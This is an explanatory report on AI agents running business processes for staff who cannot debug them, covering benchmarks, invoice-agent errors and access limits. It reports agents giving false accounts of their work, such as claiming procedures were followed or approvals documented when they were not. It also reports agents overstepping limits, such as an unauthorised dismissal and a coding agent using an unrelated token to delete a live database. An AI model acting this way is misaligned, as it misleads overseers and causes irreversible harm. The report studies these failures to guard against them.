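# AI agents in business processes: safety and reliability when the staff in charge cannot fully debug them

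## Business processes run by agents, and why their owners cannot fully debug them

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as email, spreadsheets and payment systems. A tool is a software function that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to look up a purchase order or schedule a payment. Companies use agents for routine office processes such as paying suppliers, closing the monthly accounts and answering customers. A trace records the agent's steps in one run, along with its tool calls, the results that came back and the reasons the agent stated.

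The people in charge of these processes are often domain experts, such as accountants, claims handlers or buyers, who know the task well but are not software engineers. They can usually tell whether a finished piece of work is right, but finding out why it is wrong is harder. Much of debugging, the usual way to find and remove software faults, takes skills that a domain expert does not have. It also relies on assumptions that hold for conventional programs but only partly for agents.

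### Scripts, AI steps and agents

For decades, office automation mostly meant fixed scripts, in which someone writes every step in advance and the same input gives the same output. A script for invoices might read the amount from a set position on the page, compare it with the order, and stop if the two differ. When a supplier redesigns its invoice, the script breaks, often visibly.

A script can also hand one step to an AI model while a person sets the order of the rest. In Google's Workspace Studio, for example, a "flow" has a starting event, a list of steps, and variables that carry information from one step to the next. One of Google's examples of a step is drafting a reply with its Gemini model. The model may misread an email, but it cannot skip the next step. The list has to be specific. Google's *Create a flow with Gemini AI* gives a request for a notification whenever a particular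 person emails as an example of a good flow description, and a request to "handle emails" from that person as a bad one.

People give agents instructions roughly like "handle the emails." Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the process. In a workflow, predefined code paths direct the model, while an agent keeps "dynamic control" over its own process and adapts to what it finds. Many products combine the two. For example, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* describes a tool for building agents with little or no code, which also offers "agent flows" for repetitive tasks that an agent can call as tools. The combination matters for debugging because the parts in a flow behave much more like ordinary software.

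### Building an agent in plain language

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) announced a product that lets office staff build agents by describing a job. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes the steps, none of which involve code. An employee opens the Agents page, chooses Create and types what the agent should do. The software drafts a plan, which the employee reads and edits. The employee then connects apps such as SharePoint or Slack, uploads files and adds "skills", which are instructions for a defined procedure. A preview runs the draft agent on a sample prompt. After that, the agent can work on request, on a schedule, or when another system triggers it.

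The agent uses each connected app through either the account of the person running it or a shared account that belongs to the agent. By default, the agent must ask a person before changing anything in an app, though builders can switch this off for some apps. Builders can also type a restriction, such as allowing emails only to one company's addresses, and check the rule the software generates from it.

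The builder never has to supply cases with known right answers, and can publish an agent after trying one sample prompt and looking at the output. The analytics page counts users and runs, but not how many runs came out right. Under the terms in Microsoft's overview, a customer who creates an agent in Copilot Studio is still "solely responsible for the design, development, and implementation" of it.

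### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an accounts-payable lead, who is in charge of paying a company's suppliers, builds such an agent. The company and its numbers are invented, but the job is standard, and Microsoft's product announcement *New and improved* suggests nearly the same agent as a use for Copilot Studio. A shared mailbox receives 1,000 invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice and matches it to a purchase order, the company's record of what it ordered and at what price. It then codes the invoice (assigns it to an account such as "maintenance" or "equipment") and schedules the payment. The agent handles each invoice in a separate run, which leaves one trace.

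In March the lead notices that the agent has recorded a $4,800 repair to a packing machine as new equipment. The supplier received the right amount on the right day, and no error message appeared. But a repair is a cost of the current year, while the company spreads the cost of new equipment over several years, so the accounts now overstate this year's profit. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no visible sign that anything failed.

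### Debugging the agent, step by step

An engineer with a faulty program reproduces the fault, finds its cause, fixes it and checks that the fix works. The lead can try the same steps with the packing machine.

To reproduce the fault, the lead has to give the agent the same invoice again, and this time the agent may well code it correctly. A language model builds its output piece by piece, usually choosing at random among likely continuations, so two runs on one invoice can differ. An early difference, such as which record the agent opens first, can change every later step. The second run may also differ because someone has closed the purchase order since March, or because the agent's memory, if it has one, holds new material. If the agent miscodes this kind of invoice in 2% of runs, ten repeats will all come out right with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, about 82%, and the lead could easily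 conclude that nothing is wrong. Repeating the run on live systems also risks paying the supplier twice.

The lead can use the trace to locate the cause, and current products help with this. Microsoft's *Review agent activity* describes a map of each run on which the owner can select a step and see the query the agent sent, the answer it built, the sources it cited and the sources it searched but did not use. If the agent retrieved the wrong purchase order, the lead can see that without reading any code. The status label is less useful, because Copilot Studio marks a run as complete when its planned steps have finished without an error, so the run that miscoded the repair would be marked complete.

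SharePoint Europe's *Why Is My Copilot Doing That?!*, the announcement of a talk by the consultant Peter Ruiter, suggests that the lead could often find the cause of a confident wrong answer. It says the problem is "rarely 'the AI'" and usually some combination of misunderstood intent, unexpected paths, incomplete data and side effects of connected software. Misunderstanding the user's intent is surely in part a fault of the AI, and the claim is based on a practitioner's experience rather than a count, but it is still a good reason to check the data first.

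If every lookup returned the right record and the agent still chose "equipment", the cause lies inside the model. A language model is a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, and no line in it contains a rule for telling repairs from purchases. The lead can ask Copilot Studio for a "rationale" for a tool call, but AI generates it afterwards from the agent's activity and descriptive data, and Microsoft warns that it "might not be accurate". With some models, the owner can also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes while working towards an answer. This text comes from the run itself, but it can still omit whatever determined the choice.

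In a script, the lead could fix this fault by editing one line. A customer cannot edit the model this way, so the lead adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to code repairs to machines the company already owns as maintenance. That sentence is only one of the inputs that affect the model's output, so the model may not follow it every time. The new wording may also change how the model treats invoices it used to get right, such as the installation charge for a machine the company has just bought. A more reliable fix is to take the decision away from the agent. A fixed workflow could send every repair-firm invoice above a certain amount to a person, and the lead could test that rule like any other script. Fixed rules cannot cover every decision, however, because the company wanted an agent for the judgements that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

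The fault's rarity makes the fix hard to confirm, just as it complicated the first step. If the new sentence did nothing and the fault still occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 55% chance that thirty repeats in a row will be clean. It takes 149 repeats to bring the chance of an all-clean result below 5%.

Even then, the result holds only for the parts that the lead tested, and the vendor can change those parts. Copilot Studio upgrades agents to new models automatically, and Microsoft lets customers keep a retired model for 30 days after the upgrade. Most customers' agents moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 this way in October 2025. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to migrate on May 30, 2026, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice. Their builders had a month beforehand to test replacements and could defer the migration once, by 30 days. A change can also start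 inside the customer's company. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot Studio, it said that agents using them would switch to GPT-4o automatically if the models were disabled.

Vendors withdraw whole products too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that affected Enterprise customers could no longer create custom GPTs, an older way of packaging instructions in ChatGPT, from October 26, 2026, and that the standard retirement date for existing ones is December 11. The same notes list three new models between September 29 and October 26. OpenAI keeps a version history for workspace agents, so a builder can republish an agent's earlier instructions, but this will not restore the earlier model if OpenAI has withdrawn it.

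### What no engineer can debug, and what only the lead cannot

Some of these obstacles would stop an experienced engineer too. Nobody can yet trace a wrong account code to its origin inside a large model nearly as reliably as they can find a bad line in a program. A customer's engineers also cannot make a vendor keep a model available. They could prevent unannounced changes by running a model with published weights on the company's own machines, but its inner workings would be just as opaque. An engineer can reduce variation between runs by freezing a copy of the mailbox and the order records and by turning down the randomness where the product allows it, but may not be able to eliminate it.

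Other obstacles affect the accounts-payable lead but not an engineer. An engineer can set up a copy of the accounting system that makes no real payments, write a short program that puts the March invoice through it 200 times overnight, and count the results. An engineer can also record more than the standard screens display. Microsoft describes how to log the text, source and number of results for each search an agent makes, and how to analyse the log in Kusto, a query language. Few accounts-payable leads know Kusto, and those who don't depend on the activity page, which shows an owner only their own interactions with the agent and the runs in which it used their credentials. These may be a small part of the agent's work if a whole department uses it.

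A company can solve part of the problem by lending the lead an engineer for a few days. It has to manage the rest from outside the model, through limits on the agent, tests and review. The engineer also needs the lead's knowledge of the business, such as the fact that a repaired packing machine is not new equipment.

### The precedent of spreadsheets

Staff without programming training have built important business software before, in spreadsheets. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent many years collecting studies that measured the results, and the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of academics and practitioners, has held conferences on the subject since 2000.

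Field audits, in which outsiders check spreadsheets that a company uses, found errors in nearly all of them when the auditors used thorough methods. In Panko's review *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), seven audits found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that would miss the majority of errors, and the most recent ones found errors in at least 86%. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a 2005 review by Panko of 13 studies, in which 94% of 88 spreadsheets contained at least one error; for the 43 with a cell count, 5.2% of cells were wrong on average. It also cites a later audit of 50 working spreadsheets by Powell and colleagues, which found a much lower error rate of 1.79% of 270,722 formulas, or about 4,800 wrong formulas.

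Rates this low do damage because the cells are so many. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the formula: if a proportion *p* of unique formulas is wrong, a spreadsheet with *n* of them contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 100 formulas and 95% for 300. By the same calculation, an agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong will make at least one mistake in 63% of months at the lead's volume. The formula treats errors as independent, so it overstates these chances when errors cluster, as they do when people copy a bad formula down a column or an agent misreads every invoice from the same supplier.

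Most of these errors are probably tolerable. Panko interviewed two principals of spreadsheet-auditing practices, and *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that both independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper" errors. Two practitioners' estimates are weak evidence, but the audits don't contradict them.

*Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) summarises Panko's laboratory studies, in which 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors. One experiment found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Working in pairs reduced the share of wrong cells from 5.6% to 3.8%, but 78% of the pairs' spreadsheets still had an error, compared with 79% for people working alone.

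Firms' responses to spreadsheet errors are less well documented than the errors themselves. The same paper cites Butler's finding that companies rarely wrote good practice into their procedures, and that staff largely ignored the rules where they existed. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made managers of listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting, which drew attention to the spreadsheets behind the accounts. Researchers also proposed ways to prioritize audits. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (2016), for example, presents software that picks out the files most in need of an audit. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), auditors ran an automatic scan for suspicious cells, inspected each sheet, and then talked to the person who built it. They recorded a suspect cell as an error,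 as poor practice or as fine only after that conversation.

That last stage carries over to agents because it compares the output with what someone who knows the business intended. The inspection carries over less well. Every formula in a spreadsheet is visible, the same inputs give the same result, and a corrected cell normally stays corrected. Most spreadsheets had errors even though their owners could in principle have debugged them completely.

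### How many firms use agents, and who builds them

The main official figures for 2026 cover AI of every kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of businesses used AI in a business function, or 32% when businesses are weighted by number of employees.

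Other surveys report far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, though nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's figure of 18% with 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey. Unlike the Census figure, the 78% is weighted by employment, but this cannot fully explain the gap, since the same weighting raises the Census figure only to 32%.

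The best recent figures on the adoption of agents come from McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Because these figures cover only people who answered a consultancy's questionnaire, they are probably more reliable for the direction of adoption than for its level.

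Evidence on who builds the agents is mostly anecdotes from vendors. OpenAI's launch announcement describes an agent, built by the company's accounting team, that prepares journal entries and reconciliations for the month-end close. It also quotes an AI engineering executive at the software company Rippling, where a sales consultant built and tested a sales agent "end to end without an engineering team". The agent does work that used to take each sales representative five or six hours a week. The announcement gives no error rate for either agent.

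## How well agents do office work, and the ways they fail at it

Most public evidence on agents' error rates comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known right outcomes that people use to compare models. Results depend heavily on the length of the job. The best models of late 2026 get about nine in ten short accounting questions right but still fail more than half of long finance assignments.

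### Closing the books of ten fictional companies

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the month-end close, the monthly job of completing and checking a company's accounts. Most of the researchers work at Mercor, which hires professionals to create tests and training data for AI, and the others work at Ramp, which makes finance software.

Forty-two accountants, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped design ten companies, each as it stood at the end of a month. Every company has accounting records and dozens of spreadsheets, PDFs and other files, with deliberate contradictions. The 160 tasks are typical bookkeeping work, such as entering supplier bills, explaining why spending differed from the budget, or reconciling two records (finding and explaining the differences between them). The prompt describes the result the company wants but doesn't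 list the files needed, and the agent has to find and read an average of 7.5 of them.

The accountants also wrote yes-or-no grading criteria for each task, 13.7 on average. One criterion requires the answer to give a particular total as $23,500. An AI model marked the final answers against these criteria. On a sample of 1,687 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 97.1% of the time.

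Every model attempted every task eight times. Pass@8 is the share of tasks a model solved at least once, and pass^8 is the share it solved all eight times. A company normally runs an agent once on each invoice and keeps the result, so its expected success rate is pass@1, the share solved on a single attempt. Pass^8 roughly indicates how much of that success is dependable.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best average, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, but it fully solved only 9.5% of tasks on a single attempt. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), at 21.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share solved in all eight attempts (pass^8), at 2.6%. For 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution in any run.

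The failures cluster on particular tasks. Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and 1.9% every time. If it had a 9.5% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved 55% at least once and practically none every time. Running an agent again therefore helps less than you would expect from the single-attempt score, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it nearly every time.

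An answer that earns half the marks can look finished. In one task from the published sample, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check a law firm's records of costs it had advanced to clients. The model confirmed that the main balances matched, found a labelling mistake of $2,950, and reported that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. This answer met 11 of the 24 criteria, but it missed the error that the accountants had built the task around: the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense instead of as an advance to a client. The model never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover these fees, and it treated a zero balance as proof that nothing was missing.

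To find out why the best models fail, the researchers had an AI model sort 74 low-scoring runs from the top three into categories drawn up with accountants. Fifty-three runs failed in reasoning, ten in finding information, eight in following instructions, and three in planning. None failed through misuse of a tool. Typically the agent retrieved the correct documents, often calculated the correct intermediate figures, and then applied the wrong basis or authority. Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

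Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had given a different main reason for failures on an earlier benchmark of office work. According to TechInformed, he said the biggest cause was difficulty tracking down information across several places. The tests are different, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is plausible that agents have improved faster at searching than at judging what they find.

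The APEX-Accounting scores probably understate how well agents do ordinary bookkeeping. The researchers started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept only the companies whose tasks were hardest. They also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent knows when to ask.

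Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question* makes a further objection, that tests like this one judge a model without the software that would surround it in practice. Benchek and colleagues partly tested this by running eight of the models in a second setup, modelled on Ramp's own, with features such as a block on repeated tool calls. The second setup raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. However, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) points out that this setup lacked the accounting skills, memory and controls of Ramp's actual product, which might do better.

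The scores have also risen since July. The highest score on Mercor's live leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is now 71.5%. The leaderboard uses 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 56.4%. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

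### Finance, tax, spreadsheets and company handbooks

Surge AI, another company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has built several benchmarks of office work. The one closest to the invoice agent's situation, *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents obey a company manual. It gave agents 65 jobs at fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A typical job is to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Software then checks the files, mailboxes and calendars to see whether the agent did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The agent fails the run if it misses a single criterion.

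In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 36.2%. In an earlier round, allowing one missed criterion had roughly doubled the leading models' scores. Panavas and colleagues note that the missed criterion was often an approval, a hold or a limit on what the agent should touch, so failing by one criterion was not necessarily a minor failure.

DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) is at the other end of the range. It consists of 101 short tasks, such as choosing an account for a $450 payment to Staples. The table lists its best result alongside those in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* as of November.

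| Test | Work | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualEntry's benchmark | 101 short accounting tasks | 91.1% | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon |
| HANDBOOK.md | 65 office jobs under a long company handbook | 52.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Long assignments in corporate finance, banking, credit and investing | 42.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GDP.xlsx | Analysis of professional spreadsheets | 38.3% | Gemini 4 Argon |
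| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

All three firms have a commercial interest in their results. Mercor and Surge benefit when a test shows that models still need expert data, and a hard test also attracts more attention than an easy one. DualEntry sells accounting software. When the best score in an earlier round of its benchmark was 77.3%, its co-founder told Accounting Today, in *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, that errors could spread through financial reports without "system-level controls and validation". These interests are a reason to be more careful with the firms' conclusions and choice of tasks than with their calculations. Surge has published the tasks and grading code for HANDBOOK.md, so others can rerun it.

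The scores go out of date quickly. On DAYJOB: Finance, Claude Fable 5, which led APEX-Accounting in July, scores 18.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 42.5%. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* reports that on another Mercor benchmark, of investment-banking analyst work, Google's small model Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3%. An accounts-payable lead who rejected an agent in the spring may have good reason to test a newer one.

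A high score on one test does not reliably carry over to another. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of Mercor's banking tasks but scores 5.3% on DAYJOB: Finance, although both tests cover finance work and come from firms that employ experts to write the tasks. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many of a particular company's invoices an agent will get wrong.

### Why short tasks score higher than whole processes

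A single model can also do much better on short questions than on whole jobs. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 77.64% of research questions on American corporate tax correctly in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, but passes only 9.6% of attempts on DAYJOB: Tax. The two tests differ in content and grading, so length cannot explain the whole difference. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of long professional tasks at several levels of difficulty. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports a pass rate of 26.2% overall and an average of 2.6% on the hardest level.

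One reason is that short questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them. A sample reconciliation from DualEntry gives the bank balance as $8,200, the ledger balance as $9,700 and a deposit in transit as $1,500, so the model only has to add two numbers. In a real close, someone has to discover that the deposit exists and work out which of several files records it. DualEntry also marks more leniently. Most of its tasks count as passed at a score of 0.8 or higher, and a model needs to pass only two of three runs. Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.1% under that rule, but it passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three runs.

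The other main reason is that errors compound over the steps of a job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. The invoice agent could easily need ten steps to open an email, read the invoice, find the order, compare prices and quantities, choose an account and schedule the payment. If it handled 1,000 invoices a month, it would make errors on about 96 of them, or about 10 if each step were 99.9% reliable.

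The same calculation may explain why scores on long jobs can rise so fast. Jobs in HANDBOOK.md take about 30 tool calls. If every call had to be right and the calls were independent, the July score of 36.2% would imply 96.7% accuracy per call, and the November score of 52.3% would imply 97.9%. A gain of just over one percentage point per call would account for the whole rise.

Errors at different steps are rarely independent, however. A blurred scan may cause the agent to misread the supplier, the amount and the date on one invoice, while the other invoices have no errors. If each of the ten steps goes wrong on 1% of invoices, the share of invoices with no error ranges from 90%, when no two errors fall on the same invoice, to 99%, when all ten always occur together. Independent errors give 90.4%, close to the bottom of that range. Later steps may also correct earlier errors, as when the agent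 rechecks a misread amount because it doesn't match the purchase order.

Errors can also be dependent in ways that make things worse. If the lead measured the 99% on short tasks, the rate may be lower on long runs, because agents tend to lose details as a run goes on. Errors can cluster by supplier, so a process that averages 96 errors a month could have 20 in one month and 300 in another.

A company choosing an agent for a whole process should give little weight to scores on short questions. Gemini 4 Argon scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on DualEntry's tasks (91.1% to 82.2%) but lower on DAYJOB: Finance (30.5% to 42.5%).

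### Silent errors in invoice work

Many of the failures in these benchmarks would be silent errors in a real company. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports a survey in which 84% of executives trusted AI's accuracy, while 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or outside audiences. Staff who cannot debug an agent can still learn to recognise the common kinds of silent error, because most leave a sign in the business records. Destructive actions, such as deleting those records, are a separate danger that calls for limits on what the agent can access.

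### An unwritten rule missed

Suppose the accounts-payable staff have always held a cleaning contractor's invoice until the site manager confirms the hours by phone, but nobody wrote this down. The agent finds a matching purchase order and schedules the payment the same day. Its trace shows no errors because it followed every rule it was given.

*Era by Eon* (2026) is a benchmark built around knowledge of this kind. In one of its simulated companies, a customer's contract shows a credit of zero. The correct credit is 15%, which an agent can find only by connecting the contract with a remark at the end of one of 23 recorded calls. That remark is at least in a searchable record, but much of what an experienced clerk knows is not.

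The sign to look for is a departure from the supplier's history, such as a payment a week earlier than usual or at full price when the company has always received a discount. The lead would probably notice either one, though an outsider would not, and can then write the rule down.

### The right evidence and a wrong conclusion

A supplier bills for 100 boxes, but the delivery note records 80. The agent opens the note, lists it as a source and still approves payment for 100. This pattern dominated the failures of the best models in APEX-Accounting, and the packing-machine repair may well have been another case.

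Panavas and colleagues describe a case in which a handbook required a manager's approval for any item above $5,000, but a $7,500 item had an approval message from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the message and looked up five user profiles to establish who had posted it. In its reasoning, it then confused the analyst with the finance controller, and it cleared the item. Afterwards it told the real controller that every item above $5,000 had documented approval.

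A list of correct sources is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct. To find the error, the lead has to check whether the source supports the agent's conclusion, in this case by opening the delivery note and comparing it with the approved quantity. This requires knowledge of the business but not of software.

### An early error carried forward

Suppose the company spreads the cost of equipment over five years. The agent coded the $4,800 repair as equipment, which creates a false charge of $80 a month for the next 60 months. That coding is the only mistake, and every later calculation from the entry is arithmetically correct. If the agent also looks up how it coded the supplier's previous invoice, it will use the March entry as a precedent in April.

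AccountingBench, which the research team Penrose Labs published in 2025, was an early test of this problem. It asked models to close the books of a real software company, using a year of its financial data. Each close starts from the balances from earlier months, so small errors can compound over time, as the accounting firm GMA CPA explains in its summary. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* took the results as evidence that popular models were unsuited to accurate accounting. Newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, but the benchmark's design is still useful because a test that resets the company's books after every task cannot detect errors that build up over a year.

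An error of this kind often shows up as a difference that recurs from month to month, or as a mismatch with something outside the accounts. The repair, for example, might appear in the equipment register as a machine that nobody can find on the factory floor. Comparing this month's figures only with last month's would miss the error, since both contain it.

### A rule lost in a long manual

Page 61 of a company's payment manual requires a phone call to any supplier whose bank details have changed. When an invoice arrives with new details, along with an email from a director who wants it paid today, the company's AI agent pays it without making the call.

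In HANDBOOK.md, agents often followed a recent request over a standing rule. One university handbook allowed staff to begin an involuntary dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who was not one of them sent an email ordering an immediate dismissal. In every trial that the researchers examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the full procedure, including revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one trial, at its highest reasoning setting, the model searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead. The email was not an attack, and the vice-president may not have known the rule.

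Panavas and colleagues conclude that current models treat a handbook as one more source, and that its influence fades over a run. Even in the failed runs, the models found the handbook and quoted from it. The researchers recommend putting firm controls in software outside the model.

The lead can check for exceptions that should have happened but didn't. If staff used to stop about fifteen invoices a month for a phone call or a second signature, and the agent stopped none in April, it is probably missing a rule that staff followed. Each invoice may look normal by itself, so the error shows only in the monthly count.

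### A false report of completion

At the end of the month, the agent reports that it has matched and processed all 1,000 invoices, but the accounting system contains only 988 new entries because the agent skipped twelve attachments it failed to open.

Agents can make such reports in convincing detail. In another HANDBOOK.md task, a pharmacy's rules prohibited submitting an insurance request with lab results more than six months old. The results in the patient's folder were one day too old, and the file name included the date. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file. It then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

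Nearly every failed run in the benchmark ended with a confident claim of this sort, often citing the sections the agent had violated. Panavas and colleagues call the agent's report "the least reliable artifact in the trajectory" (the trace). The lead should therefore count invoices in the mailbox and entries in the accounting system, and ignore the total in the agent's summary. A claim that the agent checked a document is also suspect if the trace doesn't show the agent opening it.

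### An action repeated after a retry

The agent asks the payment system to schedule a $2,300 payment to a supplier. The system accepts the request, but the connection fails before the confirmation comes back. The agent receives an error and tries again, which schedules a second payment, and the supplier gets $4,600. Each step is reasonable given the information the agent has.

To prevent duplicates, the setup modelled on Ramp's in APEX-Accounting blocks any tool call identical to an earlier one. It may still miss a second request with a new reference number or a slightly different description. Benchmarks also vary in how well they can detect duplicates. APEX-Accounting grades only the final answer, so a duplicate entry could escape notice. HANDBOOK.md counts the results. In a task that called for adding three meetings to a calendar of 283 events, the agent failed unless the final calendar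 contained exactly 286 events.

Two payments of the same amount to one supplier, close together, are a sign that an agent has repeated an action. Records from ordinary payment departments show that searching for identical invoice numbers is not enough to catch these repeats.

### How often people make the same mistakes

*Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an analysis of $240 billion in company payments over one year. The security firm Trustmi found errors in about 2.1% of the value before the money went out. About half of that amount was duplicate invoices and payments. Data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches made up 20% each.

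Trustmi also reviewed a year of records from a global company and found about 85 probable duplicate invoices. The company had paid 59 of them twice, at a cost of roughly $560,000 before any recoveries. In 61% of the double payments, the two invoice numbers differed slightly, such as by an added letter, and eight in ten had gone through the standard matching of invoices to purchase orders. Trustmi sells software that detects such errors, and the losses are not confirmed. Even so, conventional payment processes let through some of the same errors that people fear from agents.

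Suppose 2.1% of the lead's invoices, or 21 a month, contained errors before the agent was introduced. To match that rate over ten independent steps, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. This comparison is rough because Trustmi measured errors by value and its customers already had approval steps and duplicate checks. A fair comparison with a clerk would give the agent the same checks.

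Experts still do far better than agents on harder work. To check APEX-Accounting's official answers, independent accountants solved 20 of its tasks from scratch. They matched the official answers on all but 3 of 276 criteria, and completely on 19 of the 20 tasks. The best model fully solved 9.5% of the benchmark on a single attempt. This comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the researchers selected tasks that models did badly on but didn't select for tasks that people find hard. The accountants were also specialists, whereas the spreadsheet audits found that ordinary staff make errors in a few percent of cells or formulas, even in files their companies rely on.

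People and agents may also differ in when they make mistakes. In Trustmi's review, duplicate payments peaked in December and January, and staff entered the second copies most often on Fridays and Mondays, which suggests that workload and deadlines play a part. The working week doesn't affect an agent in this way, but its errors can cluster by supplier. Two processes with the same yearly error rate could therefore need different checks.

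## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

An accountant can correct a repair recorded under the wrong category, but if an agent deletes the accounts or pays a stranger, the damage may be permanent. A company can prevent much of this damage by restricting what the agent can access, even without understanding the agent. Two incidents with coding agents, which write and run software, show what can happen without such restrictions.

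### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the events step by step in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

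The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that it needed an access token, which works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the database was gone in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.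 Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the quotation suggests that the agent had the rule. The rule's wording covers only commands in git, a program that stores versions of code. Most people would assume that it also applied to databases, and the agent applied it that way in its reply, but only after the deletion.

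Railway later recovered the data. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

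At least two barriers were missing. The first was a delay before deletion. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API endpoint that deleted the volume at once. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to that endpoint. The second was a token limited to staging, which would have prevented this deletion. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit tokens, while Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project or environment but that the setup screens didn't make this option obvious.

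Other customers cannot count on such a rescue. In *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, forum user nouvic (2026) reported losing a live database at about the same time, with more than 200 users and no backups configured. The reply on Railway's forum was that the company doesn't offer "infrastructure-level snapshots", which is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups for everyone.

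### Replit, July 2025

The investor Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. He was working without a developer, so his position was closer to the accounts-payable lead's.
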